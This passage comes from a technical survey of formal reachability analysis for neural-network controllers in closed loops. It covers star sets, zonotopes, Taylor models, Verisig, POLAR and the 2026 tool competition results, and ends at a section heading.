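In the 2020 paper by Tran and colleagues, the lead car in the cruise control problem brakes harder. The controller again has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and the required distance is the same. The lead car starts between positions 90 and 92, at a speed that varies from case to case. The ego car starts between 30 and 31, at 30 to 30.5 m/s. Neither car is accelerating at first. The lead car then brakes with a command of −5 m/s², and the analysis covers the next 50 control steps, or 5 seconds.

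| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (s) | Nonlinear plant | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | safe | 9.60 | unsafe | 346.62 |
| 28–29 | safe | 9.45 | unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27–28 | safe | 9.82 | unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26–27 | unsafe | 17.80 | unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25–26 | unsafe | 19.24 | unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24–25 | unsafe | 18.12 | unsafe | 372.00 |

The six linear cases took 84 seconds in total on a desktop computer of the time. The nonlinear cases took about five minutes each, on average 23 times as long as a linear case.

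NNV's approximate method returns "unsafe" only after a simulated run has broken the requirement, so loose bounds cannot explain those verdicts. The table is also little evidence of the quality of NNV's nonlinear envelopes, because none of the six nonlinear cases was safe and so even a tight envelope could not have proved safety.

Tran and colleagues were surprised by the nonlinear results and attributed them to the friction term, which was missing from the model they had trained the controller on. But at 30 m/s this term lowers a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s², which shifts the car by less than 0.6 metres in 5 seconds, and it slows both cars. Either the controller had almost no margin to begin with, or the switch from a discrete to a continuous model also played a part.

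### NNV 2.0 and NNV3

Later versions mostly widened the range of networks that NNV can analyse. NNV 2.0 added support for networks with internal memory, networks that label every pixel of an image, and networks that define a differential equation. It also added support for control loops in which the plant switches between several differential equations.

NNV's ImageStar is a star whose centre and basis vectors are images instead of lists of numbers. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies the same exact split and the same triangle to each pixel. In NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues generalise the star further, so that the centre and basis vectors can also be videos or the data attached to a graph. Another new type, ModelStar, covers uncertainty in the network's own weights. NNV3 can also check fairness properties, and it has a statistical mode whose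 results hold only with a stated probability.

None of this changes closed-loop analysis. The paper's feature list includes no new type of plant, and its experiments contain no control loop. ModelStar comes closest to being useful for control loops, because controllers on small chips often store their weights with few bits, and the resulting rounding errors are a form of weight uncertainty. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a digit-recognition network, allowing weight errors in one layer as large as those caused by 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved 69 of 100 classifications correct despite these errors, compared with 13 for an older method. It doesn't yet model the rounding that occurs when a chip computes with low-precision numbers. NNV3 also doesn't support attention layers, which language models use, although the developers say they have started work on them.

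### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes in other tools

JuliaReach and CORA use different sets. JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network, which is faster than using the triangle relaxation but gives looser bounds. For the plant, it uses Taylor models, which describe the nonlinear motion with polynomials.

When CORA analyses a control loop itself, it uses polynomial zonotopes for both the controller and the plant. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each basis vector by a single coefficient, while a polynomial zonotope can also multiply it by a power or a product of coefficients. Polynomial zonotopes can therefore represent curved sets, such as the piece of a parabola formed by the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ with $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. A star is always convex, so a star containing this curve would also have to contain the area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends.

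Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use such sets to replace each neuron by a polynomial with an error bound. A quadratic already fits ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ quite well:

$$0.5x + 0.5x^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.5x^2 + 0.125.$$

The band between these curves has half the area of the triangle, and at $x = 0$ it is 0.125 wide instead of 0.5. The triangle is better at the ends of the interval, where it is exact. Polynomials also suit sigmoid and tanh neurons, which have no corner, and they can follow the curvature that a nonlinear plant adds. Kochdumper and colleagues report better results than competing methods on their test problems.

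CORA can combine this with splitting a set into pieces. Its developers report in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that it can pass many pieces through a network at once on a graphics processor.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless put CORA and JuliaReach in the same class as NNV. They don't consider a polynomial zonotope a functional enclosure, even though it contains polynomials, because its variables are not those of the system's starting state.

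## Functions of the starting state: Verisig and POLAR

Verisig and POLAR describe the state at each moment as a function of the run's starting state. If a run starts at $x_0$, its state at time $t$ lies within an error interval around $p(x_0, t)$, where $p$ is a polynomial. The command is also a polynomial in $x_0$. Because $x_0$ means the same thing in every control step, the link between state and command still holds many steps later.

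In the example system that halves its state, the plant is $x' = u$, control steps last one second, and the command is $u = -0.5x$. After $\tau$ seconds of the first step the state is $x_0 - 0.5x_0\tau$, so the step ends at $0.5x_0$. The second command is then $-0.25x_0$, and the second step ends at $0.25x_0$. A tool that stores these expressions needs to compute a range only when it checks a requirement, and the range is exact after any number of steps. With nonlinear plants and networks, the tool adds the approximation errors to the interval.

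### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function $f$ consists of a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$, called the remainder, such that $f(x)$ lies in $p(x) + I$ for every $x$ in a stated domain. The polynomial can be a truncated Taylor series, hence the name, but any polynomial that satisfies this condition is allowed.

To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the remainders. Multiplication raises the degree, so without a limit the polynomials would keep growing. The tool therefore sets a maximum degree and moves the terms above it, $r$, into the remainder. Let $R(p)$ be an interval that contains every value of $p$. Multiplying $(p, I)$ by $(q, J)$ then gives the polynomial $pq - r$ and the remainder

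$$R(p)\,J + R(q)\,I + I\,J + R(r).$$

For example, take the state $0.5x_0 + [-0.1, 0.1]$ with $x_0$ between −1 and 1, and square it. With a maximum degree of 2, the result is $0.25x_0^2 + [-0.11, 0.11]$. With a maximum degree of 1, the quadratic term has to go into the remainder, which becomes $[-0.11, 0.36]$. The analysis then has only this range and no longer tracks how the square depends on $x_0$.

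Flow*, a reachability program for differential equations, applies this arithmetic to the plant. For each short time interval, it returns a Taylor model in $x_0$ and the time $\tau$ since the interval began. Substituting a particular starting state $c$ for $x_0$ gives a much smaller set, $p(c, \tau) + I$, which contains the run from $c$. A runtime monitor that has measured the starting state could use this set.

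Tracking dependence on the starting state this way takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. A degree-4 polynomial can have 15 terms in two variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve.

### Verisig: the network as a differential equation

Flow* accepts differential equations but not neural networks. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, solved this problem by turning the network into differential equations. Their method applies to networks built from sigmoid or tanh units. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and its slope can be written in terms of its own value:

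$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z)).$$

Now fix an input $z$ and let $g(s) = \sigma(sz)$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dg}{ds} = z\,g\,(1 - g), \qquad g(0) = 0.5, \qquad g(1) = \sigma(z).$$

So a variable that starts at 0.5 and follows this equation for one unit of $s$ ends exactly at the neuron's output. For $z = 2$, it reaches 0.73 halfway through and 0.88 at the end. For tanh, the variable starts at 0 and the equation is $dg/ds = z(1 - g^2)$.

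A whole network becomes a hybrid system, which is a system that switches between several modes, each with its own differential equations. Every neuron has two variables, its input $z$ and the moving value $g$. Each hidden layer has one mode, which works as follows:

1. On entering the mode, the system sets each $z$ to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias. It resets each $g$ to 0.5 and the clock $s$ to 0.
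2. The inputs $z$ stay constant while the values $g$ follow their equations until $s = 1$.
3. The system switches to the next layer's mode. After the last hidden layer, it computes the network's output from the final values of $g$.

A small network from the paper has two inputs, $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and the output

$$u = 3\,\sigma(0.3x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1) + 5\,\sigma(0.1x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.2).$$

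When the hidden layer's mode begins, $z$ lies between 0.9 and 1.4 for the first neuron and between 0.9 and 1.5 for the second. Both values of $g$ start at 0.5. After $s$ increases by 1, $g$ lies between 0.71 and 0.80 for the first neuron and between 0.71 and 0.82 for the second. The output then lies between 5.69 and 6.49.

The variable $s$ is an artificial time, and the plant's state must stay constant while $s$ advances. Verisig combines the network's modes with the plant's equations and passes the resulting system to Flow*. The translation is exact, so any overapproximation in the computed sets comes from Flow*.

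### Can an algorithm decide what a sigmoid network outputs?

For ReLU networks without a plant, checking whether some permitted input leads to a given set of outputs is hard but decidable. Sigmoid networks contain exponentials, which make the question harder. An algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomials, but nobody knows whether one can do so when the statements also include exponentials. Such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven claim in number theory about how numbers and their exponentials can be related, is true. Ivanov and colleagues show that the question about sigmoid networks with rational weights can be written as a statement with exponentials, so it is decidable if the conjecture holds.

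Decidability can be proved without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and an interval of values for each input. The proof replaces each input $x$ by $y = e^{-x/d}$, where $d$ is a common denominator of the weights. The exponential of a weighted sum then becomes a product of whole-number powers of the new variables, so only polynomials remain. The substitution fails for a second hidden layer because its exponents contain the outputs of other sigmoids.

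The proof also requires certain exponentials to be rational numbers, including $e^b$ for every bias $b$ in the hidden layer. Computers store biases as rational numbers, and $e^b$ is irrational for every rational $b$ other than zero, so the theorem usually doesn't cover the real network. Ivanov and colleagues call the condition mild because an arbitrarily small change to the network is enough to satisfy it. The theorem also applies only to a single pass through the network, not to the control loop.

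### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it must first back up the left slope to gain momentum. Its position $p$ and velocity $v$ change as follows at each step:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.0015u_k - 0.0025\cos(3p_k).$$

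The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses $0.1u^2$ points at each step for using the engine. By convention, a controller has solved the problem if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues instead required at least 90 points from every permitted start.

Their controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. It behaves very differently from different starting points, which would have made the computed sets too wide, so they split the starting range into 13 pieces. Verisig proved the requirement for 12 of them in about three hours total, but failed for the piece from −0.6 to −0.59. The controller earned only 88 points in a simulation from −0.6, so in this case the failed proof reflected a real weakness in the controller.

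In the second study, a quadrotor with six state variables follows a planned path past obstacles and must stay within 0.32 metres of the plan in every direction for 30 control steps. It starts up to 5 centimetres off the plan in two directions. Verisig proved the requirement for each of the 16 pieces of this start set in 11 to 59 minutes, or seven and a half hours in total. The quadrotor's network has two layers of 20 tanh neurons and chooses one of eight fixed actions. If a computed set contains states that lead to different actions, the analysis has to follow each action separately, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

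Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with a method based on mixed-integer linear programming, in which an optimiser handles both continuous and yes-or-no variables. They tested networks with two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons each. The method replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces and uses one yes-or-no variable per piece, so the largest networks needed more than 100,000. The optimiser was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers, but its running time rose exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's rose linearly. The optimiser's running time was also erratic, and it solved one nine-layer network much faster than the eight-layer one. The comparison covered the networks alone because the optimiser cannot handle a nonlinear plant.

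### Verisig 2.0

Flow* is a general-purpose program and does not exploit the simple form of the sigmoid equation. Verisig 2.0 (2021), from the same group as Verisig, drops the artificial time and passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. It also uses preconditioning to slow the growth of the remainder.

A remainder is a box, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. Preconditioning stores the Taylor model as an inner function, which maps the starting state to local coordinates, and an outer function, which maps those coordinates to the current values. The tool chooses local axes that fit the current shape of the set and draws its boxes along them. Lohner's method does the same with rotated boxes, and preconditioning extends the idea to polynomials.

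Later timings by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of the speedup. For Mountain Car with a starting position between −0.53 and −0.50, Verisig took 694 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 70. For one of the 16 quadrotor pieces, the time fell from 1,837 to 961 seconds. It is unclear how much of the speedup is due to preconditioning, because the computers differed, Verisig 2.0 ran on several threads, and the later Mountain Car test required only that the car reach the top, whatever its score.

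The remainder can still grow extremely large. In *POLAR*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) ran Verisig 2.0 on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, controlled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. The first three control steps took more than five hours, and at the fourth the remainder of the network's output reached $10^{15}$.

### From ReachNN to POLAR

ReachNN, an earlier tool by POLAR's developers, fits one polynomial to the whole network as a function of all its inputs. To bound the error, it takes the largest difference between the polynomial and the network on a grid of sample points, then adds the most that the error could change between those points. This works for any continuous network, whatever its activation functions, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, just as the number of pieces does when splitting the start set. With 20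 values per input, the grid has 400 points for two inputs and 64 million for six.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect with ReachNN*, a faster version of ReachNN that uses a graphics processor. It ran out of memory on a problem with four state variables. When run on a machine with 128 GB of memory, it took between 19 minutes and almost four hours, depending on the network. POLAR took 19 to 32 seconds. ReachNN* could not prove the requirement on a cruise control problem with six variables.

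POLAR avoids the grid by approximating each neuron separately. An activation function has only one input, so fitting a polynomial to it is a one-dimensional problem however many variables the plant has. For each layer, POLAR carries out four operations:

1. It multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weight matrix and adds the biases. This gives each neuron's input $z$ as a Taylor model in $x_0$.
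2. It computes a range for each $z$.
3. It fits a polynomial to the activation function on that range and bounds the error.
4. It substitutes the Taylor model for $z$ into this polynomial, moves terms above the maximum degree into the remainder and adds the error bound from the previous operation.

The result is a Taylor model in $x_0$ for each neuron's output, which goes to the next layer.

### Bernstein polynomials and ReLU

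ReLU has a corner at zero and therefore no Taylor series there. POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials instead, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. The Bernstein polynomial of order $k$ for a function $f$ on $[a, b]$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} f\!\left(a + \tfrac{i}{k}(b - a)\right) \binom{k}{i}\, t^i (1 - t)^{k-i}, \qquad t = \frac{x - a}{b - a}.$$

For ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ and order 2, the points are −1, 0 and 1, and the function values are 0, 0 and 1. Only the last term is left, so

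$$p(x) = t^2 = \frac{(x + 1)^2}{4}.$$

ReLU curves upward, and for such functions the Bernstein polynomial never lies below the function. The gap is zero at both ends and largest at the corner, where $p(0) = 0.25$. ReLU therefore lies between $p - 0.25$ and $p$. Shifting the polynomial to the middle of this band gives the Taylor model

$$\frac{(x+1)^2}{4} - 0.125 + [-0.125,\ 0.125].$$

The band covers the same area as the triangle in NNV's star method, and twice the area of the quadratic band in CORA.

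In the controller $u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the quadratic terms of the two neurons cancel. The command is $-0.5x$ with an error of at most 0.125, so the next state lies between −0.625 and 0.625. The range computed with parallel lines was −0.75 to 0.75, and the true range is −0.5 to 0.5.

A higher order helps only slowly. The gap at the corner is still 0.19 at order 4 and 0.14 at order 8.

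For other activation functions, POLAR bounds the error by sampling along the neuron's single input. It originally did the same for ReLU, which gave a remainder at least twice as wide as necessary. POLAR's developers first used the exact bound for ReLU in their 2022 entry to the yearly tool competition, and its successor, POLAR-Express, uses it too. Wang and colleagues found that the exact bound produced tighter sets and cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds on a test problem with three state variables.

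### Taylor or Bernstein?

For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, POLAR can use either kind of polynomial. Choosing the one with the smaller error seems obvious, but it can be the wrong choice. Huang and colleagues compare two enclosures of the sigmoid near zero:

| Polynomial | Error bounds |
|---|---|
| $0.5 + 0.25x - 0.02083x^3$ (Taylor) | −0.00008 to 0.00019 |
| $0.5 + 0.24855x - 0.004583x^3$ | −0.00024 to 0.00024 |

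The Taylor polynomial is more accurate. But the neuron's input is a Taylor model, $0.1y - 0.1y^2$ with a remainder of $[-0.1, 0.1]$, and near zero each polynomial multiplies this incoming error by its slope. The slope of 0.25 turns 0.1 into 0.025, and the slope of 0.24855 turns it into slightly less. The polynomials' own errors are negligible by comparison.

After the substitution, Huang and colleagues report a remainder of about ±0.047 for the Taylor polynomial and ±0.025 for the other. The first figure seems too high, since the polynomials and intervals they give imply about ±0.026. The less accurate polynomial still has the smaller remainder, but only slightly. POLAR therefore computes both versions and keeps the one with the smaller remainder after substitution.

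### Symbolic remainders

Remainders can also cancel if the tool tracks their sources. Suppose one neuron's output contains an unknown error $e$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and two neurons in the next layer receive this output with weight 1. If both have a slope of 0.25, each passes on an error of $0.25e$, and these errors cancel when a later neuron subtracts one output from the other. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic loses this cancellation because it replaces each error with the interval $[-0.025, 0.025]$ before the subtraction, and subtracting two independent intervals gives $[-0.05, 0.05]$.

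POLAR keeps such errors in symbolic form inside the network by applying the matrix-multiplication remedy for wrapping. The matrices include the slopes of the activation polynomials. For errors that pass through the linear part of each polynomial, POLAR computes an interval only at the network's output. Errors that pass through the higher-degree terms still become intervals immediately. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

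The symbolic form ends at the network's output, so the analysis loses the link between errors in the state and errors in the command. In the halving example, the state after the first step contains an error of up to 0.125. The next command responds to the actual state and would halve this error. The analysis instead treats the response as a separate error of up to 0.0625 and adds it, giving 0.1875. The bounds can therefore still grow very large even when the polynomial tracks the starting state correctly.

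Huang and colleagues tested what each technique contributes on the twelve-variable quadrotor, using degree-4 polynomials and 50 control steps. The widths below are for the remainder of one state variable at the end, and the radius is half the width of the start set.

| Method | Width, radius 0.2 | Time (s) | Width, radius 0.4 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor models only | 0.0050 | 761 | failed | – |
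| with Bernstein polynomials | 0.0047 | 728 | failed | – |
| with symbolic remainders | 0.00092 | 403 | failed | – |
| with both | 0.00081 | 396 | 0.037 | 1,271 |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. They also save time, because tighter sets make the later steps easier to compute. With both techniques and the smaller start set, POLAR chose a Bernstein polynomial for only about seven of the 9,600 activations. With the larger start set, it chose one for about 3 percent of activations, and the analysis failed when Bernstein polynomials were not available. Doubling the start set's radius made the remainder 46 times as wide.

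### POLAR-Express against six tools

Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express, compared it with six alternatives. One was a combination they built from Flow* and α,β-CROWN, a leading program for bounding a network's output. They ran all the tools on one computer and chose the settings for each. The table shows their four largest problems with a single network each, and the numbers are the times in seconds for successful proofs.

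| Tool | Cruise control (6 variables) | Spacecraft docking (5) | Attitude control (6) | Quadrotor (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 2.8 | 45.5 | 8.6 | 529 |
| CORA | 3.7 | 33.5 | 1.9 | unsound |
| JuliaReach | unknown | 37.3 | 19.9 | unknown |
| RINO | 10.1 | crashed | 121 | crashed |
| Verisig 2.0 | 1,980 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
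| α,β-CROWN + Flow* | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

On the quadrotor, Verisig 2.0 stopped after five hours without finishing the first control step, and JuliaReach's sets grew far too large after 25 steps. RINO, which bounds the plant's motion with interval Taylor series, crashed on divisions by zero. CORA's sets did not contain all the simulated runs, so the program or its settings had an error.

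The smaller tests used six plants with four networks each. POLAR-Express proved or disproved the requirement in all 24 cases, CORA in 22, JuliaReach in 16, α,β-CROWN with Flow* in two and NNV in none. Verisig 2.0 could handle only the twelve cases with purely sigmoid or tanh networks, and it decided eleven of them.

The results support the view that bounding the command separately from the state is not enough for nonlinear plants. α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds for a network alone, but it almost never led to a proof about the closed loop. The results are weaker evidence that the command's dependency on the state has to be expressed in terms of the starting state. CORA's polynomial zonotopes don't refer to the starting state, yet CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on two of the four large problems. POLAR-Express's clearest lead was on the quadrotor, but CORA has since proved a requirement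 for a twelve-variable quadrotor in the 2026 competition.

The times for JuliaReach also need some caution, because Wang and colleagues counted its first run, whereas the tool's default setup times a second run after a warm-up. JuliaReach took between 16 and 21 seconds on every small problem, regardless of the plant or network, and spent most of that time allocating memory.

### Taylor polynomials on wide sets

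A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the point around which it is computed, usually the middle of the set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that on wide sets, raising the degree can make the polynomial less accurate. This happens because a Taylor series converges only within the distance from its centre to the function's nearest pole, which can be a complex number. The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs, but it has a pole at $x = i\pi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1, because its denominator $1 + e^{-x}$ is zero there. For a series centred at zero, the distance to this pole is $\pi$, or about 3.14.

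On the interval from −4 to 4, the series therefore diverges at the ends. A Chebyshev polynomial matches the function at points spread over the whole interval, more densely near the ends, and does not have this limit. These are the largest errors for the sigmoid on that interval:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
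| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so a Taylor error of 0.82 makes the enclosure nearly useless. POLAR can switch to a Bernstein polynomial on sets where the Taylor series diverges. The Bernstein approximation converges, but its error shrinks slowly as the degree increases.

The problem gets worse for sharp gates, which are sigmoids that switch almost abruptly from 0 to 1 and that controllers use to blend two modes of operation. The nearest pole of a gate $\sigma(x/\tau)$ is at distance $\pi\tau$ from the switching point, so halving $\tau$ halves the width that a Taylor polynomial centred there can cover. For a set centred at a distance $m$ from the switching point, the limit is the distance to the nearest pole, $\sqrt{m^2 + \pi^2\tau^2}$. This is smallest at $m = 0$, where the controller changes its behaviour. Xie and Alanwar prove that raising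 the Taylor degree cannot overcome this limit, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial of high enough degree can cover any width.

In control loops, the measured gain was much smaller. Xie and Alanwar changed only the kind of polynomial in an analysis based on polynomial zonotopes, keeping the degree at 4, and measured how wide the start set could be before the analysis failed. Chebyshev polynomials allowed start sets 7 to 22 percent wider for a pendulum, an oscillator and a plant with a sigmoid gate. The gain was 25 to 67 percent for a mechanical oscillator called TORA with sigmoid and tanh controllers, and 5 percent for cruise control. Other losses in the set representation, which affect both methods equally, limited the improvement. Both kinds of polynomial gave identical results for plants described by polynomials, and Chebyshev polynomials did slightly worse on single ReLU layers.

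In two of six safety problems, the Chebyshev version produced a proof where the Taylor version returned "unknown". The Taylor version's sets blew up at step 17 in one problem and step 21 in the other, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps. Xie and Alanwar deliberately chose start sets between the two methods' limits, so these results show that the gap can matter but not how often it does.

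Xie and Alanwar's certificates also cover less than those of Flow* and POLAR, which enclose the solution of the differential equation at every instant. Xie and Alanwar replace the equation with a standard numerical formula that computes the next state from the current one, and their proofs apply only to that formula. Covering the original equation would also require a bound on the formula's error at each step and an enclosure of the motion between steps. They argue that existing methods can supply both and that the formula's error is far smaller than the errors they measured.

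## Which control problems can be verified in 2026, and what limits their size

The yearly tool competition gives the broadest picture of what closed-loop analysis can prove. In the 2026 round, which Sasaki and colleagues published in July, four tools worked on 12 control problems. For ten of them, at least one tool proved the requirement or found a run that breaks it, though one of the ten had to be simplified first. The number of state variables is a poor guide to what the tools can handle. The two open problems have only four each, whereas one tool proved a requirement for a twelve-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds.

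### The 2026 competition

The four tools are CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. They all ran on the same 64-core server, so their times are roughly comparable, but the organisers do not rank them. The times exclude the work developers do to tune the settings for each problem, including how finely to split the start set.

NNV and Verisig both competed in the first round of ARCH-COMP's category for neural network control systems, which *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) describes. Verisig returned in 2021, and POLAR entered in 2022. NNV was still among the five tools in the 2025 round, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

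The problems and the server were the same in 2025 and 2026, so the two rounds show how much the remaining four tools improved. The list of proven, falsified and unknown cases hardly changed, and the main difference was speed. JuliaReach needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for its slowest problem after a rewrite of its Taylor model libraries.

The controllers are all small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The controller for a model of an airplane has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). Tools that analyse a network without a plant can handle some much larger networks.

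### CROWN-Reach and immrax

CROWN-Reach was developed at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and first competed in 2024 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). It uses α,β-CROWN to analyse the network and Flow* to analyse the plant. Wang and colleagues' combination of the same two programs rarely led to a proof, but CROWN-Reach passes more information from one to the other. It bounds the command above and below by linear functions of the state and inserts these functions into Flow*'s Taylor models, which preserves the command's dependence on the state. If the resulting sets are too loose, it splits the start set and analyses the pieces in parallel. It also searches for violations by simulating random runs. When the 2026 report came out, CROWN-Reach's developers were still preparing a paper detailing the algorithm.

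immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, turns the set computation into a single run of a larger system. In the simplest version, this system has two variables for each state variable of the plant, a lower limit and an upper limit. The upper limit rises at least as fast as any permitted state at that limit could, and the lower limit falls in the same way, so one solution of the larger system encloses all runs of the original. A newer version replaces the box with a shape that can have slanted sides. Solving one differential equation takes little time, and immrax proved the cruise control requirement in 0.12 seconds. Its developers can also differentiate through the whole computation, which lets them use the bounds while training a network. immrax submitted results for only five of the 12 problems, and it assumes that the network reacts continuously.

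### Results

The table shows a selection of the problems, with the time in seconds for each successful proof. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
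| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | no proof |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller start set | unknown | – | – |

The immrax result on attitude control is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues mark it as a violation in their table but describe it as a proof in their text.

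### How much the number of variables matters

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, but only six are uncertain at the start. Its position and velocity can each be off by up to 0.4 in every direction, while its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The goal band for its altitude is only 0.12 wide. CROWN-Reach split the start set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, about a hundred times as long as CORA took.

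JuliaReach succeeded on a start set a hundredth as wide as the original in each of the six dimensions, which makes its volume a trillionth of the original's. The proof took about 10 seconds. Covering the original set with boxes of this size would take a trillion runs, or about 300,000 years on the same machine. Somewhat larger boxes might also have worked, so this is not an estimate of the time actually needed, but it shows that a proof for a small start set helps little with a large one.

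The airplane model has twelve state variables too, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 2 to 7 seconds to show that its controller violates the requirement. One violating run is enough to prove this. JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable and found a violation within seven control steps. This kind of search never has to enclose a wide set of states, so extra variables add little computing time.

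More variables make verification harder when a tool has to split the start set, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables it splits. For the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and JuliaReach used 72. Many variables need not be a problem when a tool can avoid splitting, as Everett and colleagues' example of a space station component with 270 variables shows.

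### Wide start sets and small margins

Spacecraft docking is one of the two open problems. A spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks:

$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance},$$

in metres per second and metres. The plant is linear, and the analysis covers 40 steps of one second. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, which is the only one in the competition with a curved boundary, since speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares.

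The start set seems to be at least as important a cause. The spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres away along each of two axes, with a velocity of up to 0.28 m/s along each. At the nearest corner, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, and the highest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. Some permitted runs therefore begin within 2 percent of the limit, so even a slight overestimate in the computed sets makes a proof impossible. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of velocities, the highest starting speed fell to about half the limit, and the tool proved the same curved requirement in 7 seconds. With the full start set, CORA's computed set also grew out of control, although the simulated runs looked stable.

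In CartPole, the other open problem, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts 50 times per second, and the analysis covers 10 seconds, so a tool has to pass its sets through the network 500 times. From the eighth second on, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The position and the angle each start in a range 0.2 wide, so the computed set has to shrink to a hundredth of its initial width in both. Any error the tool adds at each step widens the set. CORA proved the requirement only after its developers reduced the start set to 40 percent of its width in each direction, which leaves 2.6 percent of its volume. CROWN-Reach, which lists the problem as "balancing", returned "unknown".

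GoTube, a tool in the 2024 competition, gives up certainty to keep errors from building up from one step to the next. It searches for the runs that stray furthest and computes an enclosure that holds with a chosen level of confidence. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that its developers name CartPole as an example of the systems it can handle. Because the enclosure is statistical, it is not an envelope in the strict sense.

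### The shape of the requirement

In the attitude control problem, a network turns a rigid body such as a satellite. The problem has six variables and a strongly nonlinear plant, but three tools verified it in 3 to 7 seconds. Each variable starts in a range only 0.01 wide, and the safety requirement is weak. A state is unsafe only if all six variables lie in certain narrow ranges at once, so a tool only has to show that at least one variable is outside its range at every moment. In the double pendulum problem, all four variables start in a range 0.3 wide and must stay within limits throughout. CORA could not prove this, and JuliaReach took 14 minutes.

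Proving that a system reaches a goal is also harder because the whole computed set must fit inside the goal. A loose set can still prove that a system avoids a distant region. In one competition problem, a simple car model reaches its goal only at the very end of the 10 seconds. To verify this, JuliaReach split the start set into 21 pieces and evaluated its Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds, because the set for the last short time interval is wider.

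The other causes are harder to separate because the problems differ in several respects at once. TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, comes with three controllers. JuliaReach proved the requirement for two of them in about 0.1 seconds each, but needed 240 pieces and 66 seconds for the ReLU controller. However, the ReLU problem also has a start set three to five times as wide in most directions, control steps twice as long and a time horizon of 20 seconds instead of 5. Cruise control has a start set 20 metres wide, which would be too wide to verify for many plants, but the cars' equations are almost linear and the requirement holds by a wide margin at the start.

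In the competition, network size explains little of the difference in verification time. The controller for the car that reaches its goal at the last moment has 500 neurons, and three tools finished in 7 to 11 seconds. The standard navigation controller has only 128 neurons in its hidden layers, but CORA took almost seven minutes. The competition provides no evidence on whether size matters more for controllers with many thousands of neurons.

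### Advisories instead of continuous commands

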